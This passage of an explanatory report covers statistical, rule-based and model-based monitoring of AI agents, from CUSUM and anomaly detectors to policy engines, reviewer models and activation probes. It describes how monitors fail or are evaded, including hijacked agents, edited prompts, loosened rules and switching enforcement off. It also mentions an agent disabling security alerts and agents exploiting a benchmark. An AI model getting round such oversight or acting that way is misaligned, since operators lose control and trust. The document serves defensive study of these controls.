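For the long request, D² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4, so D is about 2.1. For the short request, D² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40, so D is about 6.3. The short request is much more anomalous because something other than the customer's message took up the time. The agent might have been retrying a slow tool or doing work that nobody requested.

This measure assumes that normal sessions form a single cluster around the average. If half of an agent's normal sessions are very short and half very long, a medium-length session sits near the average and gets a low score, even though normal sessions are never medium-length.

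### Comparing two periods

After an edit to the system prompt, each session may look normal by itself, but comparing the frequencies of actions before and after a certain date can reveal the change. A common measure for this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of frequencies and M is their average, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all the possible actions. The result is 0 when the frequencies are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when the two periods have no actions in common.

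Suppose the refund agent's automatic approvals rise from 5% to 20%. The average frequencies are 12.5% for approving and 87.5% for passing the request to a clerk. The first half of the formula gives 0.016 and the second 0.011, for a divergence of 0.027. Although the maximum is 0.69, this is large compared with chance variation, since two days of 1,000 unaltered decisions each would produce a divergence of only about 0.00025 on average.

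Frequencies can also be compared between groups of traces instead of between dates. *Hodoscope* (2026) does this with groups such as the traces of different models on the same task. It summarises each action, places the summaries on a two-dimensional map according to their meaning, and looks for areas where one group has many more actions than another. Without a prior description of the misbehaviour, it found a known exploit in a coding benchmark, in which agents found the answer in the software repository's history. A person still has to look at the map and decide whether an unusual cluster matters.

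### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

Daily comparisons make the retailer wait until the end of the day. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, updates after every decision. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses it to find the point where a model's reasoning becomes confident, gives the standard form:

S₀ = 0, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(q(xₜ) / p(xₜ)))

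Here xₜ is the latest observation, p(xₜ) is its probability under normal behaviour and q(xₜ) is its probability under the altered behaviour that the operator wants to detect. An observation that is more likely under the altered behaviour raises the total Sₜ, and one that is more likely under normal behaviour lowers it. The total never falls below zero, so a long normal period can't push it low enough to hide a later change. The software raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a chosen threshold h.

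Suppose the retailer wants to know quickly if automatic approvals jump from 5% to 20%. Each automatic approval adds ln(0.20 / 0.05) = 1.386 to the total, and each request that goes to a clerk adds ln(0.80 / 0.95) = −0.172. Starting from 0, one automatic approval takes the total to 1.39, and three requests that go to clerks then bring it down to 0.87.

While the agent behaves normally, the total falls by about 0.09 per decision on average and stays near zero. After the jump, the average change per decision is

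0.20 × 1.386 − 0.80 × 0.172 = 0.140

The retailer sets h = ln(1,000,000), which is 13.8, so at least a million normal decisions will pass on average before a false alarm, or about 1,000 days at the refund agent's pace. Ten automatic approvals in a row would trigger an alarm. After a jump to 20%, the average delay is about 13.8 / 0.140 = 99 decisions, which takes the agent less than two and a half hours if requests arrive evenly around the clock. It approves about 20 refunds in that time, about 15 more than usual.

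This first-order estimate assumes that:

- the normal rate really is 5%, and the altered rate really is 20%;
- the change happens all at once and lasts;
- the total is at zero when the change happens;
- each decision is independent of the others;
- the software records every decision.

The delay is also only an average, with a standard deviation of about 45 decisions. The estimate leaves out two small, opposing effects. The floor at zero slightly shortens the wait, and the last step usually carries the total a little past h, which lengthens it.

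If the normal rate were above 11%, the total would climb steadily and cause false alarms without any manipulation. If the altered rate were below 11%, the total would keep falling on average, which is one reason small changes are hard to catch. The independence assumption fails when a batch of broken kettles brings in many similar requests at once. *Trivium* (2026) gives the general rule that the delay grows with the threshold and shrinks as each observation provides more information, but guarantees this only for changes large enough to detect.

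A version used in medicine could help with the kettles. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes risk-adjusted CUSUM charts, which compare a hospital's results with those expected for its particular patients. It also notes that statisticians have retrospectively applied a related sequential test to deaths at Bristol, where the concern was children's heart surgery, and to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of them. A retailer could similarly raise the expected approval rate for a product with a known fault. But someone who can report a false fault could also raise the expected rate.

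CUSUM has a weaker record on conversations with language models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a detector on one model, GPT-4o mini, and applied it unchanged to two others. The detector caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama 3 and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3. Part of the problem was that it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change came at turn 34. But the researchers also concluded that the detector did not transfer between models. The p and q estimated for one agent can be wrong for another, so a retailer that replaces its agent's model has to estimate them again.

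### Detectors built for agents

An agent's behaviour can change legitimately because its goal has changed. If the refund agent also answered questions about late deliveries, its mix of tool calls would change whenever a courier went on strike. MI9, the framework from Barclays, therefore keeps a separate baseline for each goal. Wang and colleagues record how often events, tools and sequences occur under each goal, then compare recent behaviour with those frequencies using Jensen-Shannon divergence. For quantities such as response times, they use the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks old and new values together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher.

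A manipulated agent could declare a new goal and so avoid comparison with its old baseline. MI9 therefore adopts a new baseline only when the declared change fits the agent's behaviour and outside context, and it keeps monitoring for manipulation of the goal itself. For a new agent with no history, MI9 uses a baseline from similar goals or sets cautious thresholds.

The design is sensible, but no published result shows how well the drift detection works. The 99.81% detection rate on synthetic scenarios is for the whole framework, and many of the violations were obvious, such as a sequence of actions that skips an approval. The paper's "false positive rate" divides wrong detections by all detections, whereas the false-alarm rate used here divides them by the number of normal sessions.

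*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) replaces a purely statistical baseline with rules learned from normal traces. It needs only the tool calls that a gateway records. It first works out which tools normally lead to which others and divides each trace into short units. A language model then summarises the units into conditions. In a clinic, for example, it might learn that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics. A new trace fails if its calls come in an unfamiliar order or break a learned condition, as when the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

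The researchers tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, one for clinic referrals and one for company purchases. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained unfamiliar and malicious sequences, and the other half contained familiar sequences in which the task or a tool's reply was slightly altered. In the clinic test, TraceAegis with the language model DeepSeek-V3 caught 141 of the 150 unfamiliar sequences and 148 of the 150 slightly altered ones. DeepSeek-V3 alone caught 120 and 113, respectively.

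The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the language model. The published scores for the clinic test imply a rate of about 3% with DeepSeek-V3 and 36% with Gemma 3, a smaller model. At 1,000 normal sessions a day, those rates would produce about 30 and 360 false alarms respectively.

The researchers also tried TraceAegis on a real agent that looked for security vulnerabilities at a technology company. Colleagues testing its defences created 140 anomalous sequences, including one in which the agent wrote its report before verifying the findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of them. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test.

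These results are good evidence that learned rules can catch quite subtle errors within a session, but weaker evidence that they can catch an edit that leaves each session plausible and changes only how often the agent approves. The method also never discards a relationship between tools that it has learned, so if a manipulated trace gets into the training data, the sequence it contains will count as normal from then on.

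*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in contrast, uses examples of failure to train a detector. The researchers took successful agent traces, inserted an error at a chosen step and had a language model continue from there. The errors included faulty reasoning, wrong tools, pointless loops and carrying on after the task was finished. The resulting dataset had 63,484 traces, half normal and half anomalous, with a record of where each error began. The researchers then trained a small language model to judge whether a trace was anomalous and identify the first bad step.

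On held-out traces, the model's F1 score was 81.8%, against 70.4% for the same model without the training. F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alerts that are correct, and here it is averaged over the normal and anomalous classes. The trained model also identified both the step and the nature of the error in 53.8% of cases, which could save an investigator a lot of reading. No untrained model did so in more than 9.1% of cases.

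The anomalies in TrajAD were synthetic procedural errors, some obvious and some subtle, rather than manipulation. An agent that follows an unauthorised instruction efficiently makes none of these errors. Training on known kinds of failure also brings TrajAD closer to signature matching, so it loses some of the original appeal of anomaly detection. However, a version trained without any tasks in simulated physical environments still detected errors there almost as well as a version trained on them, though it was worse at locating them.

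*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026), the strongest recent test of this approach, is less encouraging. It reviewed eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis and TrajAD. Where the test data mixed normal and abnormal traces, 16% to 86% of traces were attacks or anomalies, far more than an operator is likely to meet. Six of the eleven evaluations included no test on a second benchmark or source.

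The researchers then trained several detectors of their own on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces that includes complete, partial and delayed hijacks. When they tested these detectors on AgentDojo's recorded runs of agents under attack, AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One design had reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it within AgentDojo. The detectors had apparently learned features of each benchmark, such as fixed phrases in the attacks, rather than general signs of hijacking.

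Even within AgentDrift, detectors struggled with unfamiliar tools. When fewer than about half of the calls were to tools from the training data, the detectors that had performed best became the worst. This was largely because the training data contained no unknown tools, so one detector had never learned how to handle the symbol for them. Hiding some tool names during training mostly fixed the problem.

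Abbasi and colleagues tested their own detectors and one reconstruction of a published design, so their results don't show that TraceAegis or TrajAD would fail in the same way. The results do suggest that operators should test any detector on their own agents' traces before relying on it, and again after adding tools.

Detection results are usually better when the change in behaviour is larger. The monitor in *Recursive Governance*, for instance, flagged all seven drifting agents and none of the ten normal ones, but the drift was simulated and so large that the seven agents scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold.

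### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google offers a commercial version of these ideas called Agent Anomaly Detection, which by September 2026 was in private preview for agents that companies build and run with Google's tools. The service uses OpenTelemetry records and requires the operator to capture prompts and responses, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that works in layers. Fast statistical and machine-learning models scan all sessions and pick out unusual ones. A language model then reads these, determines whether they indicate a threat and writes an explanation. If necessary, a further layer examines individual tool calls and their arguments. Most sessions never reach the language model, which keeps costs down.

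Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an agent that manages an inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly from different starting points until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call causes an error or explicitly breaks a policy. The statistical models flag the session because of the number and repetition of the calls, and the language model identifies the pattern as systematic scraping. The service reports a critical finding with a probability of 95% and recommends measures such as limiting how often the user can call the tool.

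The two steps should be combined because a count of calls can't distinguish scraping from a large but legitimate stock check, and reading every session with a language model would be expensive. Even then, the language model can't determine whether somebody authorised the user to copy the catalogue unless the trace contains that information.

The 95% is also hard to interpret. According to Google Cloud's developer reference, a finding's score indicates how likely the session is to contain a true anomaly. The 95% would be accurate if about 95 of every 100 findings scored 95% were correct, but Google's overview gives no accuracy figures.

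Google runs its anomaly detection service alongside an older one that looks for recognisable malicious activity, such as connections to internet addresses with a bad reputation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. Neither seems likely to detect the refund agent's edited guidance. The edit involves no suspicious address, and the agent still looks up the order, checks the photo and pays. The anomaly detector's first layer would probably classify those sessions as normal and never pass them to the language model.

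## Policy engines that check actions against rules

A policy engine checks each tool call against written rules before the call takes effect, regardless of how unusual the call is. If someone manipulates the refund agent into requesting a $5,000 refund, the engine can block the request even when the agent's justification is convincing and the session's anomaly score is low.

### From a proposed call to a verdict

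Suppose the refund agent proposes to pay $62 for the coffee grinder. An enforcement point, typically a gateway between the agent and its tools, holds the call and sends the details to a decision point, which evaluates the rules and returns a verdict.

The policy engine's verdict depends on the agent's identity, the call's arguments and what has happened so far. The platform that runs the agent should supply the identity, as Millstone, Akidau and colleagues argue in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), because an agent that stated its own identity could escape the stricter policy written for it. Software called a connector translates the arguments into terms the rules use, such as an action and an order. The history might include an earlier approval or the number of refunds already paid that day.

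If the engine allows the call, the enforcement point forwards it to the payment provider. If the engine blocks it, the agent gets an error message. If the engine escalates it, the call waits until a clerk decides. Engines normally block any call that no rule allows, so when the rule writers forget a case, a refused refund is more likely than an unauthorised one.

Designers disagree about how much the error message should reveal. Google's Sapien engine (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, *Sapien*, 2026) returns the condition that a blocked call failed to meet. On a benchmark of long office tasks, the agent recovered from 84% of blocked actions within one retry. The engine from Millstone and his colleagues returns only a generic failure message, which reveals less about the rules to a manipulated agent but also gives an unmanipulated one less help.

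Amazon Web Services (AWS) made such an engine generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the engine works at a gateway outside the agent's code, so a security team can change the rules without changing the agent.

### The three requirements of a reference monitor

In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that checks every action against a policy. Since the 1970s, security engineers have required that the system always invoke it, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to verify.

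A refund agent with its own password for the payment provider could pay customers without going through the gateway, which would break the first requirement. The gateway should therefore hold the password. Removing a tool from the agent's tool list does not help if the agent can still call it. Some designs also leave some tool calls unchecked. Progent, an engine from the University of California, Berkeley and two other universities, can run as a separate proxy without changes to the agent, but it then can't check built-in tools that bypass the proxy.

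A line in the system prompt such as "never pay more than $50" fails the second requirement because the same model interprets the limit and reads customer messages, so a hostile message that misleads the model can defeat the limit. A policy engine outside the model avoids this, provided the agent can't write to the engine's rules or stored history.

Unlike a large language model, a short program that compares amounts can be checked line by line, but the connector has to be correct too. If it omits the currency, a $50 limit might let £50 through. Rules about what tools return also need a description of the results, which is often missing. Millstone and colleagues cite figures showing that only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers surveyed in 2026 came with one.

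### Two rules for the refund agent

The AWS engine uses Cedar, an open-source language for such rules. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, each Cedar rule permits or forbids something, specifies who may do what to which resource, and can add conditions. A rule for small refunds could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"pay_refund",
  resource is Order
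)
when { context.amount <= 50 && context.amount <= resource.price };
```

The agent may refund up to $50, but no more than the price of the order. The price should come from the order system, so that the agent can't justify a larger refund by misstating the price.

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the surrounding software has to add escalation. In *OpenKedge* (2026), a design for controlling agents that change cloud infrastructure, rules can carry a label that sends the action to a person. The conditions can also test a statistical score, such as whether a trust score is below 0.8.

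Under the second rule, the agent may refund more than $50 only after a clerk has approved that amount for that order, and only once. This rule concerns a sequence of events, so the engine must keep track of some of what has happened. It can use a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them when certain events occur.

The machine for this rule has three states: "no approval", "approved" and "paid". A clerk's approval moves it from "no approval" to "approved", and a matching payment moves it from "approved" to "paid". No other event changes the state. The engine runs one machine for each order and stores the approved amount with the state. The coffee-grinder session might go as follows.

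| Event | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent looks up the order | No approval | Allow | No approval |
| 2. Agent requests payment of $62 | No approval | Escalate | No approval |
| 3. Clerk approves $62 | No approval | (not a tool call) | Approved |
| 4. Agent checks the photo | Approved | Allow | Approved |
| 5. Agent requests payment of $62 | Approved | Allow | Paid |
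| 6. Agent requests payment of $62 | Paid | Block | Paid |

Events 2, 5 and 6 are the same call with the same arguments, but each gets a different verdict. No rule based only on the current call could do this. The machine also retains the approval while the agent checks the photo, whereas a Markov chain would have lost it after one step.

The approval in event 3 must come from the approval system itself, so that a forged manager's approval in the agent's stored history has no effect on the machine. The forgery may still lead the model to request the payment, but the engine will escalate the request.

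### MI9's conformance engine

MI9, the Barclays framework, includes a "conformance engine" that checks agents' actions against rules. Wang and colleagues turn each rule into a finite-state machine that can match kinds of events, their order and the time between them. In their example, a bank transfer puts the machine into a "pending approval" state, and a manager has 60 seconds to approve the transfer before the engine reports a possible violation. They typically limit a pattern to fewer than ten events, partly so that people can audit it.

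The machine in this example starts when the agent calls the transfer tool, so it prevents an unapproved transfer only if other software holds the money in the meantime. The paper also claims that records arriving very late may cause the engine to miss violations but never to report false ones. That is hard to reconcile with the 60-second limit, because a late approval record would let the time run out on a transfer the manager had approved promptly.

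On its synthetic scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81% of attempted violations but blocked only 57.8%. OpenTelemetry combined with a policy engine blocked 11.6%. These figures again cover the whole framework, and MI9 did not have to stop a real agent. Wang and colleagues leave adversarial testing to future work.

### What an execution monitor can enforce

A better engine could support more complicated sequences, but any monitor of this kind is limited in what it can enforce. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterised the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before a violation. According to Basin and colleagues' (2012) summary of his result, such policies must be safety properties.

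A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, where any violation shows at some finite point. Let P be the set of runs that a policy permits and σ a run that it does not permit. P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P ⇒ σ has a finite beginning τ such that no continuation of τ is in P

The theorem holds because a monitor has seen only the beginning of a run when it decides whether to stop the agent. If it stops one run, it would also stop every other run that began the same way. It can therefore reject a run only if some finite beginning already rules out every acceptable continuation. The rule about large refunds meets this condition because nothing that happens after an unapproved payment can make the payment approved.

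Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien does not provide liveness properties, which are requirements that something good must eventually happen. One example is "the agent eventually answers every customer". However long a customer has waited, this requirement has not yet been broken, because the answer could still come later. If the agent stops working because of a planted instruction, it makes no forbidden call, so Sapien does nothing.

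A 14-day deadline would turn the requirement into a safety property, since a missing answer would be a definite violation once the deadline passed. But an engine that can only block calls could not prevent that violation, because blocking calls does not produce an answer. Schneider's theorem is about monitors that can only stop the program. Later research proved that monitors able to suppress or insert actions can enforce some properties beyond safety. An engine that can insert actions could, for example, pass a neglected request to a clerk.

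Information-flow requirements fall outside the theorem's limit for another reason. They concern a comparison between runs, and a monitor checks one run at a time. Suppose the retailer requires that a customer's postcode not influence the agent's decision. A trace may show that the agent read the postcode and then refused the refund, but it does not show whether the postcode affected the refusal. To find out, the retailer would have to know what the agent would have done with a different postcode and everything else the same.

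The engine can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as never showing the agent a postcode. This still does not fully guarantee the original requirement, because the agent may infer the postcode from the delivery charge. In tests by Millstone and colleagues, four final answers contained an exact protected value that had never entered the agent's context. In another trial, an agent obtained information from the number of rows left after filtering.

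A policy engine can't enforce "serve the customer's interest" for a more basic reason: nobody can define it in terms of the recorded events. Two customers may receive identical refunds after identical conversations, even though a repair would have been better for one of them. The retailer can write rules for parts of the requirement, such as never refunding less than the agreed amount, but an agent could follow them all and still treat customers badly.

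### Test results

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Before a bank transfer, for example, the engine might check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. The paper tests handwritten rules on a coding agent given 750 risky instructions in 25 categories.

The paper reports that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code from running, but its results by category add up to 333 flagged programs out of the 422 that the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which, according to the researchers, the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. They also judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless. They had written the rules from the dataset's own descriptions of the risks, so the test provides little evidence of how well AgentSpec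 handles unforeseen ones.

AgentSpec prevented every hazardous task by a simulated household robot, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Evaluating the conditions took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task.

The right rules for a refund agent are much the same every day, so people can write them in advance. A general-purpose assistant may summarise an inbox in one session and pay a bill in the next, and it should be able to send money only in the second. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write rules for each task and update them as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, compares each update with the existing rules. An update needs approval if it allows any call that the old rules blocked, and otherwise takes effect automatically.

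On AgentDojo, the benchmark of agents facing planted instructions, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The GPT-4o agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent. In these tests, the setup automatically approved every expansion of the rules, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo instead, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

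Sapien also writes rules for each task, but its rules can cover sequences of calls. If a user asks the assistant to refund whoever sent money last week, the assistant must first list the transactions and can then pay only a sender and an amount from that list. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then checked whether the rules allowed any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%.

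Sapien and Progent were tested differently, so Sapien's remaining attack success rate of 5% to 7% does not make it weaker than Progent, whose rate was 1.0%. In Progent's tests, the model could ignore a planted instruction, and it resisted about 60% of the attacks without any engine. Sapien's test did not count the model's own resistance. Sapien's test is more relevant to a defender who expects manipulation through the system prompt or the model's weights.

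With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did without an engine. The delay was a bigger drawback. Tasks took 66 to 144 seconds on average, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without Sapien, because writing the rules took 43 to 100 seconds per task. A fixed check took less than a millisecond.

Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda tested a Cedar-based engine that also filters what tools return to the agent. They ran 3,621 trials across several configurations, using imitations of the business systems Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. The failure rate fell from 57.6% with written instructions alone to 0.2% when the engine was added.

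The share of requests that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but many of those fulfilled without the engine had involved a failure. The share of work completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 percentage points (confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). These results apply to a simplified prototype, not the product Redpanda runs.

### Manipulation that breaks no rule

Suppose the refund agent follows the edited guidance, which lets it pay when a fault is "likely". It looks up an order, checks the photo and pays $38. The amount is below both $50 and the price, so the first rule allows it, and the second rule does not apply. The other nine or so extra refunds that day pass the same way. The agent is misusing a permission it needs for its job, and Shi and colleagues explicitly place such attacks outside Progent's scope.

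This kind of attack is harder to stop. On Toolathlon, the benchmark of long office tasks, the attackers' goals required only tools and data that the agent needed for its legitimate task. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of these attacks, and a list of permitted tools ruled out 32.4%. Across the models tested, 84% of the remaining attacks could be told apart from legitimate behaviour only by judging meaning, usually the meaning of text that the agent had written. For example, one goal was to change a rejected job candidate's result to "strong hire" in an interview summary.

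One response is to tighten the limits on amounts and rates. If an attacker controlled the refund agent completely, the first rule alone would allow 1,000 payments a day of up to $50 each, or $50,000 in total. A limit of 70 unreviewed refunds a day would reduce the maximum to $3,500. The retailer also needs a limit on the total for each order, since the agent could otherwise refund the grinder in two payments of $31 without a clerk's approval.

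Such limits are better at containing damage than at revealing a subtle change. The edited guidance leads to about 60 unreviewed refunds a day, which is below the limit of 70. If the retailer lowered the limit to 55, the unaltered agent would exceed it on about one day in five, because its daily total varies around 50. The limits also need a count shared across all sessions, because an engine that restarted its count with each session would never count more than one small refund.

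### Mistakes in rules written by a model

Companies increasingly use language models to write rules. The AWS engine, for example, converts plain-language instructions into Cedar rules. In the AgentSpec study, rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87.26% of risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while handwritten rules prevented them in all eight. One of o1's rules applied the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. Another banned a household robot from pouring anything, so it could not water a plant.

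Sapien's model made similar mistakes with later models. One rule looked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database called the hotel "London Luxury", so the engine blocked a legitimate action. Another rule used the wrong name for an argument, which left the real argument unrestricted. A wrongly blocked action soon produces a complaint, but an unrestricted argument may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

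Automatic checks can catch some of this. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that checks the Cedar rules a model writes for correct syntax, references to things that don't exist and contradictions, then sends any errors back to the model to fix. But a rule that allows refunds up to $500 instead of $50 would pass all of these checks. A person who knows the intended limit has to read the rule or test it with sample calls.

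A model that writes rules from the agent's instructions also creates a path for manipulation. The system in *Autoformalization* takes the agent's system prompt as an input. If someone edits that prompt and the operator then regenerates the rules, the new rules may permit what that person requested. Sapien reduces this risk by giving its rule-writing model only the user's request and the tools' documentation, but it assumes that both are genuine. Progent's solver would flag a loosened rule, but the flag helps only if the approver rejects the rule. An earlier analysis, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), warned that hostile text in a tool's result could cause Progent's update mechanism to relax its restrictions.

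### Protecting the policy itself

The policy is part of the oversight channel, so an attacker can change the rules instead of targeting the agent directly, as in the earlier example of an administrator who raises the refund limit from $50 to $80.

A digital signature can prevent some unauthorised changes. Authorised staff sign each version of the policy with a secret key, and the engine refuses to load a file whose signature does not match. But last year's policy, with a more generous limit, would still have a valid signature, so the signed file needs a version number, and the engine should refuse any version older than the current one. If the engine also records the version with each verdict, an investigator can find every refund it approved under that version. Redpanda's product ties a clerk's approval to the exact request and the policy version.

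Signatures do not stop an insider who holds the key. If two people have to sign each change, an attacker has to corrupt, deceive or impersonate both. The second person still has to read the change carefully. In February 2025, xAI's reviewers missed the unauthorised line in Grok's prompt. An operator could use a comparison like Progent's to direct attention to the riskiest edits. Raising the limit to $80 allows new calls and would need two signatures, while lowering it to $30 would need only one. The lower limit could still do harm by sending the clerks more requests than they can handle.

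Dividing authority over the rules also helps. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, the data owner sets limits on what any agent may do, and the team that builds an agent can only restrict it further, so someone who gains control of the team's rules can't exceed the owner's limits.

The operator has to protect the enforcement setting and the records used to apply the rules, as well as the rules themselves. According to Help Net Security, Sysdig's product starts policies in an alert mode, which does not enforce them, and switches to enforcement when the customer is ready. Anyone who could switch such a product back to alert mode would disable the rules without editing them. The operator can include this setting in the signed file, and can regularly check enforcement by submitting a harmless test call that the engine should block. If an attacker can add himself to the list of clerks, he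 can approve a $5,000 refund, and the engine will allow it because the rules permit it.

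## Reviewer models and layered monitoring

A person reading the trace of a $5,000 refund for a $62 coffee grinder would notice the problem at once, even if the policy engine had allowed the payment. But few retailers can pay people to read a thousand traces a day. They can instead use a reviewer model, a language model that reads another agent's trace and judges whether the behaviour was authorised.

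That judgement can't be made from an anomaly score, which measures only how unusual a session is, or from a rule, unless somebody foresaw the case. OpenAI gives an example in a December 2026 post on measuring alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers intend. A user told an agent not to send messages on the workplace chat service Slack. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. Changing notification settings may be common and permitted, so whether the agent was allowed to change these depends on what the user meant, which a reviewer has to work out from the conversation.

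### What a reviewer reads and returns

Suppose the refund agent, running on the edited guidance, pays $38 for a kettle that "sometimes" switches itself off. The retailer gives the reviewer the trace, a description of the agent's task and the agent's permissions. The reviewer might return:

- Verdict: probably not authorised
- Severity: low
- Reasons: the guidance requires an obvious fault, but the photo shows an undamaged kettle and the customer describes an occasional problem

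The severity helps staff decide how soon to look at the case, and the reasons direct them to the relevant part of the trace.

This verdict depends on which guidance the reviewer receives. If it takes the permissions from the trace, it reads the edited text and approves the refund, because that text requires only a "likely" fault. The retailer has to supply the last approved version instead, and store it where someone who can edit the prompt can't access it.

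OpenAI offers a reviewer of this kind to outside developers. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for them, the reviewer checks whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly in consequential situations, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The agent doesn't wait for the verdict, so an action may be complete before the reviewer flags it, and stopping the conversation afterwards does not undo the action.

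The alerts identify the request and give a category of concern, but they contain no transcript or full report, and some give no reason. OpenAI warns that a flag does not prove the agent acted against instructions, and it advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. The service monitors requests made through OpenAI's Responses API but not its Chat Completions API, so developers also need to check that it covers their software.

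### Probes on the model's activations

OpenAI monitors its own agents in layers that reserve the most resource-intensive checks for suspicious cases, as Google's anomaly detection service does. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) numbers these layers from 0 to 3.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, to determine what to write next. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses some of these numbers to estimate the probability that the model is doing something of interest, such as deceiving a user. *Rogue AI agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this white-box monitoring. Black-box monitoring uses only external behaviour, which the essay defines to include the chain of thought as well as tool calls and final answers.

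In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b))

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant. Developers find the weights by collecting activations from sessions they have already labelled as harmless or concerning, then fitting the formula to those labels.

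A real probe may use thousands of activations, but a simplified one could use two, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and a constant of −1. If a session produces activations of 2 and 1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is 82%. If another produces 0.2 and 1, the total is −1.2 and the probability is 23%. A 50% threshold would flag only the first session, while a 20% threshold would flag both. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI sets its probes to catch as many potential problems as possible, even if that causes false alarms.

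Probes take little compute because the model has already calculated the activations. However, their output includes no reasons, and they may work poorly on behaviour unlike their training examples. They also require access to the model's internals, which a retailer that rents its model over the internet usually doesn't have.

Other developers use probes in a similar way. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of research papers from January 2026, describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that both run probes first and send suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's system screens for assistance with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and Google DeepMind's screens for assistance with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind found that existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tested. Both systems target people who misuse a model,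 so their results provide little evidence of how well probes detect an agent that exceeds its authority.

### What a random 5% sample can estimate

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. It does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions gives an estimate of how much the probes miss. Suppose the probes leave 100,000 sessions unflagged. The reviewer reads 5,000 of these at random and finds unauthorised behaviour in three. Since it read one session in 20, the best estimate is that the probes missed 3 × 20 = 60 such sessions. If they correctly flagged another 140, their detection rate is about 140/(140 + 60) = 70%.

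Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. The number of missed sessions could plausibly be from about 12 to 175, which would put the detection rate between 44% and 92%. Even if the reviewer had found nothing in the sample, the probes could have missed up to about 60 sessions.

The calculation also counts only the misbehaviour that the reviewer recognises. If the probes and the reviewer both miss a kind of misbehaviour, it never appears in the results and the probes look better than they are. An operator could check for this by having people read a small part of the sample.

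### From a flag to a person

Layer 1, the reviewer model, reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, and checks them for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. One comes from OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. The other comes from training OpenAI's most advanced models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

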